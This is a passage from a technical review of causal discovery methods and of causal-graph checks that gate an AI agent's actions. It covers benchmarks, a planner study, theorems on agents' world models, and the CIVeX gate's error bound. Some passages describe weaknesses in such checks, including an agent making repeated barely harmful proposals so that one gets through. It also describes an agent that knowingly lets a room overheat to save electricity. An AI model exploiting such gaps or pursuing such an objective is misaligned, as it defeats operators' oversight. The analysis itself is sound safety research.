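In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) tested their network, also called FoundCause, on 14 datasets that were not used to train it, each with 8 to 46 variables. They compared it with 7 pretrained methods and 11 classical ones, counting PC at two significance levels as two methods. FoundCause had the highest average F1, 0.531, narrowly ahead of GRaSP, a score-based search over orderings of the variables, at 0.516. FoundCause had the best score on only three of the datasets.

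Eight of the datasets are simulations on published graphs, for example of a medical diagnosis. The other six are measurements from the light tunnel, from proteins in human cells (two datasets) and from PetShop, an online shop made of many small services (three datasets). Averaging the published scores separately for the two groups changes the ranking:

| Method | F1, eight simulated datasets | F1, six measured datasets |
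|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| GRaSP | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| GES | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| TabCausal, later version | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| PC, 1% significance level | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| CDFM | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Connecting all pairs with a correlation above 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

FoundCause ranks first because of its scores on simulated data. On measured data, every method in the table scores between 0.28 and 0.43, and thresholding correlations is not far below the rest. Six datasets from three systems are too few to rank the methods reliably, but every method except the correlation baseline scores much lower on measured data than on simulated data.

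The light tunnel was the easiest of the measured systems for several methods. Given 20 variables and 10,000 records, CDFM scored 0.69 and GES scored 0.57. GES found 20 of the 39 true connections and reversed none of them. PC found 11 and scored 0.10.

PetShop resembles the software that GuardedAct repairs. Each variable is the average response time of one service, and the arrows run from a service to those that call it, since a slow service delays its callers. Under high traffic, FoundCause drew 26 arrows. Eleven were correct, eight ran the wrong way, and seven joined services with no direct connection. The true graph has 42 arrows, so recall was 26%. If the method has an independent 26% chance of finding each arrow, it will find both arrows of a two-arrow route only about 7% of the time. A path check on such a graph would probably miss many of the services a fault can reach.

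On the protein data without experiments, FoundCause found 9 of 17 connections but got the direction right for only one. It does better when the task is only to identify which of two causally related variables is the cause. On 102 such real pairs, it was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.6% for CDFM. Its accuracy falls to 68.4% when pairs from the same source are given less weight.

FoundCause also reports which pairs of variables share a hidden common cause. To test this, Blöbaum and colleagues removed 15% of the variables from each of the 14 datasets. The F1 score for the flagged pairs was 0.09 for FoundCause, 0.06 for FCI and 0.05 for CDFM. On simulations like those it was trained on, FoundCause scored only 0.30. So when FoundCause does not flag a pair, that is not evidence that an effect check's estimate for the pair is unconfounded.

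Missing values in a log reduce accuracy further. When Blöbaum and colleagues randomly deleted 30% of the values of half the variables, FoundCause's average F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.43 and GRaSP's from 0.52 to 0.46.

### Rivers and genes

The causal graph of a river system is largely known because water flows downstream. *CausalRivers* (2025) provides discharge measurements from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria, with a causal graph for each region built from several sources. The data are nonlinear, change over time and contain hidden influences, such as rain, which can raise the level at many stations at once. Faltenbacher and colleagues recount related work on the causes of floods, in which PC-based methods missed some key mechanisms even with very large samples.

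*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) tested discovery methods on data from large-scale experiments that disturb genes and measure the response of individual cells. Methods that used these interventions did no better than methods that used only observations, although they do better on synthetic data. Many methods also scaled poorly to so many variables. Experiments can in principle show which way a causal link runs when observations can't, but current methods may fail to extract that information from large, noisy datasets.

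### A panel of company finances

Rivers and laboratory machines produce dense streams of continuous measurements, but the data in many organisations consist of rare, dated actions and slow, uneven outcomes. In November 2026, *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues) studied such data from 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters, covering 71 types of corporate action and 11 financial statement items, such as revenue and equity.

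Without seeing the data, three annotators judged whether each action directly affects each item through an accounting mechanism. They labelled 222 pairs direct, 429 not direct and 130 uncertain. The methods had to reproduce the labels for the 651 pairs marked direct or not direct.

Before running any discovery method, Jonnalagedda and colleagues measured the properties of the data that could cause trouble:

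- **Heavy tails.** Excess kurtosis, which is zero for Gaussian data and grows with the share of extreme values, was between 4,043 and 83,688. After they capped the most extreme 1% at each end, it was still between 18 and 451. The top 1% of records carried 27% to 76% of each item's sum of squares, so a regression may depend mostly on a few hundred records.
- **Near-random walks.** Five of the 11 items changed so slowly that 31 quarters could hardly distinguish them from random walks. Successive records of such an item repeat much of the same information. The 89,931 company-quarters were worth as few as 3,645 independent observations for some items.
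- **Rare actions.** The median action occurred 620 times, in 0.7% of company-quarters. When the researchers planted an artificial effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, a simple test needed about 752 occurrences to find it 80% of the time. Forty of the 71 actions had fewer.
- **Bundled actions.** For the median action, 89% of occurrences fell in the same quarter as another action by the same company, which makes their effects hard to separate.
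- **Related outcomes.** The other ten items together explained up to 83% of an item's variation, which leaves little independent variation for a test that holds them fixed.

The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a direct pair above one that is not direct. They compared only pairs with the same action, so that frequent actions had no advantage. Guessing normally gives an AUROC of 0.5, but here a method could score higher just by recognising which companies act and which items they tend to affect. The researchers therefore shifted the dates of the actions by at least five quarters, reran each method, and subtracted the new score from the original. A third score ranked the actions for each financial item separately, so that knowing the item gave no advantage.

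| Method | AUROC within each action | Excess over shifted dates | AUROC within each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| LiNGAM for repeated measurements | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| Average change after the action | 0.646 | 0.111 | 0.571 |
| Linear Granger test | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| NOTEARS for nonlinear time series | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
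| MiTCD, a neural Granger method | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
| NOTEARS for linear time series | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |

A Granger test checks whether one variable's past helps predict another. No discovery method beat cross-correlation, which only compares each action with the later values of each item. Within each item, the gap between cross-correlation and the best discovery method was small enough to be due to chance. The scores are generous because the researchers chose every method's settings using the same labels they scored it on. PCMCI+ was too slow for them to try many settings, so its score does not show what the full method could achieve.

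A version of FCI for time series did even worse. In 32 runs it never drew an arrow, certain or possible, from an action to an item that the action directly affects. Nearly every edge it kept was double-headed, which Jonnalagedda and colleagues attribute to the small number of variables it could hold fixed. A path check would count these edges in favor of allowing an action.

A further experiment shows that the choice of method is only part of the problem. For each flow item, such as revenue, the researchers ran a regression that held fixed its direct causes according to the expert graph. If the graph is complete and correct, only direct effects should remain. But 64% to 83% of the detectable associations labelled "not direct" remained across four versions of the data, and the AUROC fell from 0.647 to 0.533 on the unscaled data.

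Missing causes in the expert graph, hidden common causes and the limits of the tests could each explain the low scores, so the scores do not prove that the graph is impossible to learn. A typical surviving association would disappear if a hidden cause explained 1% of the remaining variation in both action and outcome. The labels are also uncertain, since the annotators agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. The data did carry some signal, because a simple test that compared companies taking an action with the other companies reached an AUROC of 0.658, higher than on any version with scrambled labels or dates.

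### What a ranking assumes

These studies rank the same methods differently, and Kugler and colleagues argue that no neutral benchmark could settle which ranking is right. A benchmark's designer chooses the graphs, noise, sample sizes and measure of success, and each choice favours methods whose assumptions fit it. In their comparison of random graphs with chains, for example, FLOP and DirectLiNGAM swapped places because of the size of the equivalence classes.

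Density has a similar effect. FLOP quickly became less accurate as arrows were added to random graphs with 50 variables, while DirectLiNGAM and a method that sorts variables by variance stayed about as accurate. A better search would not have fully fixed this, because the best-scoring graph was no longer the true one. On chains, stronger arrows made the variance method more accurate and did not affect the others.

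Removing one artefact from a benchmark can introduce another. Some designers rescale each variable during the simulation so that its variance no longer reveals the causal order. Kugler and colleagues show that this restricts the arrows to a narrower range of strengths, closer to violations of faithfulness. Methods that rely on faithfulness are therefore at a disadvantage on the new benchmark. The researchers conjecture that every benchmark has some bias of this kind, and note that variance may increase along the causal order in some real data.

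Their remedy is to state a benchmark's choices as assumptions, then vary them gradually until each method fails. A user could then ask which side of the breaking point their own system is on, which would be more useful for a safety check than an average score. Their experiments cover only simulated linear systems without hidden causes, so they provide little evidence about absolute accuracy elsewhere. The drop in accuracy from simulated to measured data in FoundCause's tests is also hard to explain by a bias towards one method, because it affects methods with very different assumptions.

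### Easy and hard environments for an agent

Parts of an agent's environment resemble the light source and sensors in the light tunnel. On a test bench, for example, an agent might set processor speeds at random and record the power draw every second. The effects are strong, direct and roughly linear, and the agent can produce thousands of independent records, so current methods should find most of these arrows. They may still miss an influence that appears only in unusual conditions, such as the effect of the tunnel's small lamps or of a backup battery whose state matters only during a power cut.

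The causal graph of a running server room is harder to recover because the controller hides the effect of the load, outside weather acts on several variables at once, and successive temperature readings repeat much of the same information. The wind tunnel result shows that a method designed for time series can fail even on a well-understood system of fans and sensors.

The causal graph of a network of software services is also hard to learn from response times, as the PetShop results show. But operators can often record which service calls which, which gives them much of the graph without causal discovery. The remaining difficulty is finding influences that don't appear in the call records, such as competition between two services for the same disk.

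Rare emergency actions resemble the company panel most closely. Operators seldom restore a backup or move all work to another site, and they usually change several other things when they do. Suppose they shut down the cooling plant once a month for maintenance. Finding an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would require 752 shutdowns, which would take more than 60 years in one room or about eight months across a hundred similar rooms. By the same scaling, an effect of a full standard deviation would require only about eight shutdowns, but a test on eight events is unreliable when the data are heavy-tailed. If the operators always reduce the load before a shutdown, the log contains no data on what happens at full load, however many shutdowns it records.

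## Whether a better graph makes an agent safer

Discovery benchmarks count the wrong arrows in a learned graph, but the operators of a server room care about how many harmful actions the agent takes. Two studies from 2026 measured both. Some theorems also make it possible to infer an agent's causal knowledge from its good performance. If they applied to a server room, a checker could rely partly on the agent's record instead of on a learned graph.

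### A planner with a perfect graph

Madapathi's planner is a simulation check that also chooses the action. It receives six candidate actions, simulates each for three steps, and discards those that take the hazard variable past its limit at any step. It then picks the remaining action with the best predicted result for its goal. If none remain, it does nothing.

Madapathi tested it on seven simulated systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. The conditions were favourable because every arrow ran from one time step to the next, there were no hidden common causes, and the 10,000 training steps included random interventions. The hazard variable was always the one with the most direct and indirect causes, so the model had to trace harm through the graph.

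A violation score of 0 matches an oracle that simulates with the true equations, and a score of 1 matches a planner that predicts no change whatever the action. Even the oracle sometimes breaks the limit, because it starts from a noisy reading of the current state. On the 10-variable systems, the oracle broke the limit in 8.6% of episodes on average, compared with 14.0% for the planner with the learned graph and 33.5% for the no-change planner.

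The table shows the scores for actions that set one variable, as in training, and for actions that set two, which were not in the training data. The last row for each size gives the best score among three neural models that use no causal graph.

| Variables | Model | Wrong arrows | One-variable actions | Two-variable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | True graph | 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 10 | Learned graph | 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
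| 10 | All possible arrows | 76.8 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 10 | Best without a graph | – | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 20 | True graph | 0 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 20 | Learned graph | 3.3 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 20 | All possible arrows | 319 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 20 | Best without a graph | – | 0.53 | 0.54 |

On the 10-variable systems, the learned graph was exactly right in all 15 runs, yet about a quarter of the avoidable violations remained. Madapathi traces these to the noisy starting state and to equations fitted to noisy observations. The planner also had no safety margin, so it accepted any action whose predicted path stopped just short of the limit.

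Surplus arrows did little harm when the action set one variable: about 77 of them raised the score only from 0.25 to 0.30. They mattered more for unfamiliar combinations of actions, probably because a model with too many inputs can fit the training data in ways that fail elsewhere. Similarly, on the small systems, the planner with the learned graph was safer than the best model without a graph in only 8 of 15 paired runs with one-variable actions, but in 13 with two-variable actions.

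Missing arrows seem more harmful. On the 20-variable systems, the learned graphs lacked two to four of their 56 or 66 arrows and had no surplus ones, and the score was 0.41 instead of 0.34. Madapathi attributes the gap to the missing arrows, but two systems are weak evidence. The score also fell to 0.33, with just as many arrows missing, when the training data showed what a different action would have done under the same noise.

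In another version, a neural network translated the readings into internal (latent) variables, and the model learned a graph over those. An action on the third reading set the third internal variable, but nothing in training made the two correspond. It was as if an order to reduce the cooling changed some mixture of cooling and load. The score on the 10-variable systems rose to 0.68, with an average of 7.9 wrong arrows. Applying the same model's actions to the readings themselves halved the score to 0.34, so acting on the wrong variable caused much of the damage.

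A model with internal variables and every possible arrow had the lowest score for one-variable actions on these systems, 0.20. It had the extra data on alternative actions, so comparing it with the true graph's 0.24 is not fair. Still, this model would have ranked last by number of wrong arrows.

### An empty graph that looked accurate

An earlier version of the same study reported that a causal model had reduced safety violations 36-fold, from 18% with a Transformer to 0.5%. Madapathi reran the experiments and found that in every run the model had learned a graph with no arrows.

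The reported structural Hamming distance had hidden this. On the 10-variable system it was 8, which looks small beside the 90 possible arrows, and the first version presented the result as a precisely learned graph. But the true graph had eight arrows, so an empty graph has a distance of 8. On every other system, too, the distance equalled the number of true arrows and did not vary between runs. Reporting recall would have exposed the problem immediately, because it would have been zero.

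The first version's output also showed that the penalty against loops had fallen to exactly zero, as it must when there are no arrows. Each possible arrow had started at the threshold for inclusion, and this penalty and the one against surplus arrows had pushed all of them below it.

The safety task also failed to reveal that the graph was empty, because every candidate action set the hazard variable or the goal variable directly. A model could avoid harm using only the fact that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. In a server room, such a test would check whether the agent refuses to set the air temperature directly to 40 degrees, but not whether it predicts that reducing the cooling will heat the room.

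The Transformer failed for an unrelated reason. The unsafe values lay between 1.6 and 2.5, but it had been trained only on values from −1.5 to 1.5. After Madapathi moved the limits so that every action lay inside the training range, its violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. Madapathi withdrew the 36-fold claim. A useful test needs actions that cause harm through at least one other variable.

### CausalNav and a correlation that could not appear

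Zhang, Goel and Ahmad asked in *CausalNav* (August 2026) whether a more accurate graph makes a controller better. Their answer was no, but the controller's design made any other answer nearly impossible.

CausalNav combines a trained policy, which scores the available actions, with a planner that simulates short action sequences on a learned graph. The researchers tested it on CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and Pendulum, where it chooses among five torques to swing a pendulum up. After training, they also tested the agent with a heavier and longer pole or pendulum.

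On CartPole, the learned graphs averaged an F1 of 0.59 and 6.8 arrows over ten training runs. The true graph has five arrows. For each run, Zhang and colleagues compared CausalNav's return, the total reward in an episode, with that of a reference controller. The correlation between F1 and CausalNav's benefit over the controller was −0.15 (p = 0.67). With the altered pole, it was −0.18.

Three gates limited how the planner's advice could affect the scores. The planner's predictions during an early part of training had to be accurate enough, its influence shrank when the policy strongly preferred one action, and its top-ranked action had to match the policy's. Because of this last gate, the advice could only raise the score of an action that already ranked first. In the tests the agent always took the top-ranked action, so the graph never changed what it did.

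Zhang and colleagues prove this property and acknowledge that any difference on CartPole must come from the policy, which averaged three copies of a component where the reference controller had one. The benefit in their correlation therefore comes from the extra copies. A perfect graph and a random one would have produced the same returns, so one would expect a correlation near zero in either case.

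Even if the graph could affect the actions, ten runs would be too few to show much. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.15 extends from about −0.71 to +0.53, which includes fairly strong relationships in both directions. The same runs gave a correlation of +0.71 (p = 0.02) between prediction error and benefit, meaning that runs with worse predictions tended to show a greater control benefit. Zhang and colleagues treat that result as confounded.

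The individual runs show that a graph can be relatively accurate and still give poor predictions. One run had the second-highest F1, 0.71, but by far the largest prediction error, and the first gate rejected all of its advice. F1 does not measure the size of each effect, which a simulation needs.

On Pendulum, CausalNav ignored the planner in all ten runs. Zhang and colleagues describe a fixed rule that switches the planner off whenever more than two actions are available, and Pendulum has five. They still present the result as the gate correctly detecting an unreliable model from its prediction error, although they trained no graph on Pendulum, so there was no prediction error for the gate to use.

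Abstaining was the better choice on Pendulum. During development, a version that relied more on the planner scored 34 to 54 points worse than the policy alone, which scored around −1,250. But the number of actions is a poor guide to whether a graph is reliable, and Zhang and colleagues concede that they chose this rule after seeing only two tasks. Under it, a server room agent with three possible actions would never use its graph, however accurate the graph was.

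### From low regret to a causal model

Good behaviour may guarantee a good causal model, even if the reverse is not true. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent's regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to the environment, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its choices alone. Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible.

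The proof uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent must decide, without seeing any readings, whether to sound an alarm. Its utility is 1 if it is right about whether the room will overheat and 0 if it is wrong. We tell the agent that someone will fix the load at a high level with probability q, and will otherwise hold the temperature at a safe value. If a high load causes overheating with probability p, the overall chance of overheating is q × p, and the alarm is the better choice when this exceeds one half. So if an optimal agent switches to the alarm at q = 0.8, we can infer that p = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

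An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 may switch early or late, at any point where q × p is between 0.45 and 0.55. A switch at q = 0.8 then shows only that p is between 0.56 and 0.69. The width of this range is proportional to the regret. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Arrows with effects smaller than this error can be missing from the reconstructed graph, which can cause false clearances here too.

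The theorem covers every variable that directly or indirectly influences the agent's utility, including variables that the agent can't observe. In return, it makes strong assumptions:

- The agent must perform well under every local intervention on every environment variable, and under random mixtures of these. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it.
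- No single policy may be best in every environment, since an agent could then do well without knowing anything about the environment.
- The agent's decision must not influence the parts of the environment that affect its utility. This fits an alarm or a medical diagnosis, but not an agent that controls a cooling plant.
- A set of finely tuned systems, with measure zero, is exempt. In one such system, a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and not its average, so it never affects the best decision.

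Despite the last condition, the cancelling effects in the server room with the stronger plant do not by themselves make the theorem inapplicable. The required changes include locking the cooling at a constant level, which exposes the direct effect of load. An agent whose alarms remain nearly optimal when the cooling is locked needs to know about this effect. But confirming that its alarms remain nearly optimal requires testing the locked plant at high load or having another trustworthy way to predict the result.

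Richens and Everitt expected the restriction on the agent's influence to be mostly a convenience for the proof. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect the environment, and gave an algorithm that extracts causal knowledge from optimal policies.

### Agents that pursue long goals

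A record of completed tasks is easier to collect than a record of performance under every possible intervention. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes them fully and can reach any state from any other. A world model here is a list of transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to another after each action.

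A goal can consist of up to n steps in sequence, and the agent may also face a choice between two such sequences. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, for every goal. If P is a true transition probability, the agent's choices then determine an estimate whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again uses a switch in preference. The agent must choose between making a transition happen at most k times in n attempts and making it happen more than k times. The value of k at which its preference changes reveals the transition's probability.

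For n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, the error is at most 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard while its choices imply no risk of overheating when the true risk is 1%. Reducing the bound to 0.005 for this transition requires an n of about 880. The theorem is weakest for rare transitions, which include the dangerous ones in a well-run server room.

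If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing a single short-sighted policy that is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

Their theorem also leaves open how variables influence each other within a time step. If the state consists of flow and pressure, almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with an arrow in either direction between their current values. A log with one record per minute has the same ambiguity. An agent can plan perfectly without resolving it, as long as nobody changes the mechanisms. Adapting to changed mechanisms requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment.

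Richens and colleagues also trained agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Even so, the transition probabilities the researchers extracted from them had a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

### Average performance and single transitions

Requiring the same success rate for every goal is unrealistic. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can meet this requirement if it decides deterministically from the current state and the goal. For any allowed failure rate below 1, the agent exceeds that rate on some sufficiently long goal. Theorems that take n to be very large therefore describe agents that don't exist.

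Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with an average over a set of test goals and also allows the agent to choose at random. If the average regret is at most d, as a share of the best possible success rate, then the average error in the transition probabilities is at most

t/√n + d/c,

plus a term of order 1/n. Here c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and the analyst can choose any γ between 0 and 0.5. With γ = 0.25, n = 1,000 and an average regret of 5%, the two terms are 0.055 and 0.075. For a fixed γ, longer goals reduce only the first term. The second depends on how well the agent performs.

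A model with a low average error can still be completely wrong about a dangerous action. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. A model can have an average error of 0.01 across them while predicting entirely the wrong next state for ten of the 100 combinations of state and action, if it is perfect for the rest. Switching off the cooling at full load could be one of those ten, and the average would be the same as if it were not.

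The error bound for causal effects must also include the largest difference between what usually follows an action and what would follow if someone imposed it. This difference disappears when the agent sees everything that influences both the action and its result. In the power cap example, skilled operators acted on unrecorded conditions, which made the difference large enough to reverse the sign of the effect. Nayebi also shows that even perfect knowledge of the effects of actions is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a different action would have prevented a particular shutdown.

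When an agent can't observe the whole state, we can infer much less from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives the extreme case in which every state produces the same observation. The optimal policies then don't depend on the transition probabilities, so watching the agent can't recover them. Nayebi proves that optimal bets at even odds can also leave the agent's predictions undetermined, because they show only whether the agent thinks an event's probability is above or below one half. Bets at many different odds solve this problem. With bets at ten thresholds and an average regret of 1%, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.0225, which is a root-mean-square error of at most 0.15.

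Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using only goals whose best success rate depends on that transition. For n = 50 and δ = 0.1, their bound for a transition with a probability of 0.01 is about 0.013, lower than the earlier 0.021 but still higher than the probability itself. They prove that, for transitions without a certificate, the agent's behaviour does not identify the true model.

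This suits a safety check better than an average does, because the checker can focus on transitions into the danger zone. However, Lu and colleagues' certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and tests whether the agent's choices are compatible with it. A checker that already knew how likely the room is to overheat after a given action would have little need for the certificate.

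If the checker can look inside the agent, it can instead try to recover the environment's dynamics from the agent's Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of how much each action is worth in the long run. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which this is possible. In experiments, the extracted models were accurate even when the set of goals fell well short of what the theory requires. The method does not cover partly observed environments or agents that learn no Q-values.

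### Predicting the agent outside its record

The theorems above assume that the agent is known to perform well across many changes or goals. Usually a checker has only a record of what the agent did in one environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how far such a record can predict the agent's choices after something changes.

The agent is assumed to make the decision with the highest expected utility according to a causal model that correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the original environment. The checker knows these effects from data but doesn't know the agent's model, so it can rule out a decision only if, in every model compatible with the data, some other decision is better.

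One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned the effects of both exactly, for patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. Now it must treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Suppose the outcome is either good or bad. Treatment A is certain to remain better than treatment B in the agent's model only if

P(level and good outcome | A) + P(level and bad outcome | B) − 1

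is greater than zero. In the example, 40% of the original patients had this blood pressure. All of them did well on one treatment, and half of them did well on the other. The expression is −0.4 for the apparently better treatment and −0.8 for the other, so the checker cannot exclude either choice. The other 60% of patients never had this blood pressure in the data, and the agent may believe anything about how they would respond.

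If the decision does not influence blood pressure, neither of the two probabilities in the formula can exceed the share of patients who had the level naturally, so their sum can be greater than 1 only if that share is above one half. Suppose a server room's cooling plant was locked during 1% of the record, and the agent made the right decision every time. Without further assumptions, the expression for its behaviour in a room with a permanently locked plant is at most 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, so the record rules out practically nothing.

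Loosening the assumptions makes prediction harder still. If the agent's beliefs can differ from the observed probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the value for one treatment falls from −0.4 to −0.55, and the value for the other falls from −0.8 to −0.88. If the agent knows that something about a variable has changed but not what, Bellot and colleagues prove that no record, however long, can rule out any decision.

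Data from several environments help because each one narrows the set of models the agent could have. Knowledge of the causal structure also helps, for example that no hidden common cause links blood pressure with the outcome once another recorded variable is held fixed. But relying on such knowledge is circular if the checker is using the agent's record because the checker's own causal graph is uncertain.

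### What a year without incidents shows

Suppose an agent has run the server room for a year without overheating it. This is good evidence that the room will stay cool under similar loads, weather and equipment. It is much weaker evidence that the agent has a correct causal model, because a well-tuned controller would have kept the room cool whatever the agent believed. The theorems assume tasks on which an agent performs worse if it lacks causal knowledge.

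A checker can safely test what an agent expects to happen after each action by offering it hypothetical bets, if the agent answers them as it would real ones. The checker could vary the odds and compare the probabilities implied by the agent's choices with the checker's graph. If the graph has no path from load to temperature but the agent bets as if there were one, the checker has a reason to refuse the action and investigate. Agreement is less informative when the agent and the checker learned from the same log, because a hidden common cause can mislead both in the same way.

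The year's record also reflects the agent and the check working together. If the check blocked 20 attempts to reduce the cooling, the absence of incidents shows little about what the agent would have done alone. If the agent never proposed a dangerous action, the check was not tested that year, and an empty graph would have produced the same result.

Causal knowledge does not make an agent safe either. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse of their main theorem, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. An agent rewarded for saving electricity can know exactly how far the room will warm and turn the cooling down anyway. Bellot and colleagues find that an agent's past behaviour places no limit on what it will prefer in a new situation if its real objective may be unrelated to the one the checker observes.

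## What guarantee a check can give when its graph is learned

An agent's record is weak evidence about actions it has never taken, so the operators of a server room would want a guarantee that covers each new verdict. Rovai proves one for CIVeX, the gate that let an agent add a database index. The guarantee limits the chance of executing a harmful action if the causal graph is correct. In CIVeX, the operators supply the graph. If the graph is learned from a log instead, the guarantee needs an extra term.

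### CIVeX and its bound

CIVeX treats each proposed action as an intervention and estimates its effect on some measure of utility. It works from a committed graph, which the operators fix in advance and in which a double-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause. In the identification step, CIVeX looks for a way to calculate the effect from logged data under that graph, for example with an adjustment set. If it finds one, it estimates the effect and computes a one-sided lower confidence bound. There are four possible verdicts:

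- *Execute*, if the lower bound reaches a threshold, such as zero, and the action's cost is within a limit.
- *Reject*, if the effect is identifiable but the bound or the cost fails.
- *Experiment*, if the effect is not identifiable but the action is cheap and reversible. The agent then collects randomised data and applies again.
- *Abstain*, if the effect is not identifiable and an experiment would be too costly or irreversible.

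Every "execute" verdict comes with a certificate that records the graph, the assumptions, the calculation and a fingerprint of the data, so an auditor can repeat the decision.

The proof of the bound is short. Call an action harmful if its true effect on utility is negative. With a threshold of zero, CIVeX can execute a harmful action only if the lower confidence bound lies above the true effect. A valid bound at level α does this with probability at most α, so

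P(execute and harmful) ≤ α.

Besides a correct graph, the proof assumes that the confidence bound has its stated coverage, that one case does not affect another, and that the log contains cases with and without the action at every level of the adjustment variables.

With α at 5%, the bound limits harmful executions as a share of all proposals, although Rovai sometimes describes it as a rate per executed action. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposals are barely harmful and 5% of those, or 45, pass. If half of the 100 harmless proposals also pass, 47% of the executed actions are harmful, but the bound still holds because 45 is less than 5% of 1,000. The bound also applies to only one proposal at a time. An agent that makes 20 barely harmful proposals, each judged on fresh data, can get at least one through 64% of the time.

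In Rovai's tests on 1,890 simulated tool calls, CIVeX executed no harmful action. In 840 of these cases, hidden common causes were strong enough to reverse the apparent effect, and CIVeX still achieved 81% of the utility of a verifier that was given the true effects. But the committed graph marked those hidden causes, so identification failed, as it should. In those cases, CIVeX did better than refusing every action only because it could run experiments, which the benchmark simulated as ideal randomised trials.

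Rovai's test of wrong graphs has the same limitation. It replaced recorded confounders in the graph with double-headed arrows, which mark the confounding. CIVeX again executed nothing harmful, while correct executions fell from 32.4% to 17.9% of cases. But a learned graph can lose a confounder without any such mark, as when the missing arrow from sensor to cooling made a cut in the cooling look harmless, and neither the proof nor the test covers that case.

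### Adding the chance of a wrong graph

Suppose a discovery method supplies the graph. The graph is wrong for the query if the calculation derived from it would give the wrong value for the effect even with unlimited data. Let δ be the probability that the method returns such a graph from a log of the available length.

A false clearance can then happen in two ways. Either the graph is right for the query and the confidence bound fails, which has a probability of at most α, or the graph is wrong for the query, which has probability δ. Therefore

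P(false clearance) ≤ α + δ.

This assumes that separate data choose the graph and estimate the effect. Using one log for both can increase the α term.

Only errors that affect the query's answer count towards δ. In the server room, a missing arrow from cooling to temperature misleads a path check but can leave an effect check's estimate unchanged. *Press ECCS to Doubt (Your Causal Graph)* (2024) describes a tool that uses such differences to save experts' time. It asks an expert about one arrow at a time, starting with those that matter most to a particular effect estimate. In a preliminary evaluation, ten questions chosen by its best method did over 60% better than ten random ones.

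The coolant system shows how large δ can be. Its links from pump to flow and from flow to pressure both have a coefficient of 0.2. Suppose again that the agent's action would raise the flow enough to lift the pressure by 2, and that the tolerance is 1.5. If PC misses the weak correlation between pump and pressure, even a check that uses the worst member of the equivalence class allows the action.

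The table gives δ for this system and for one with coefficients of 0.1. In the second system, the agent would have to raise the flow twice as much to do the same harm. The bound is α + δ, with α set to 5%.

| Records | δ, coefficients of 0.2 | Bound | δ, coefficients of 0.1 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 26% | 89% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 83% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 0.02% | 5% | 71% | 76% |
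| 40,000 | almost 0 | 5% | 49% | 54% |

The confidence bound would fail 5% of the time only if the harm barely exceeded the tolerance. Here the harm is well above the tolerance, so nearly all false clearances come from wrong graphs, and their actual rate is close to δ.

The two terms also differ in use. Fresh data produce a new confidence bound, so failures of the bound tend to affect different actions each time, but a wrong graph causes errors on every action that depends on the faulty part until the graph is replaced. If a hundred operators each learned a graph from 10,000 records of their own, about two or three would have a check that always allows this action.

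### Why the log cannot supply δ

The operators can't determine δ from their log. They can estimate the two direct links accurately, but the correlation between pump and pressure equals the product of those links only if the graph is a chain, and they are using PC to find out whether it is.

Rerunning PC on resampled versions of the log doesn't solve the problem. If the pump and the pressure happen to be uncorrelated in the original sample, they will be nearly uncorrelated in most resamples. PC will then return the same wrong graph about 95% of the time, so the graph will look stable.

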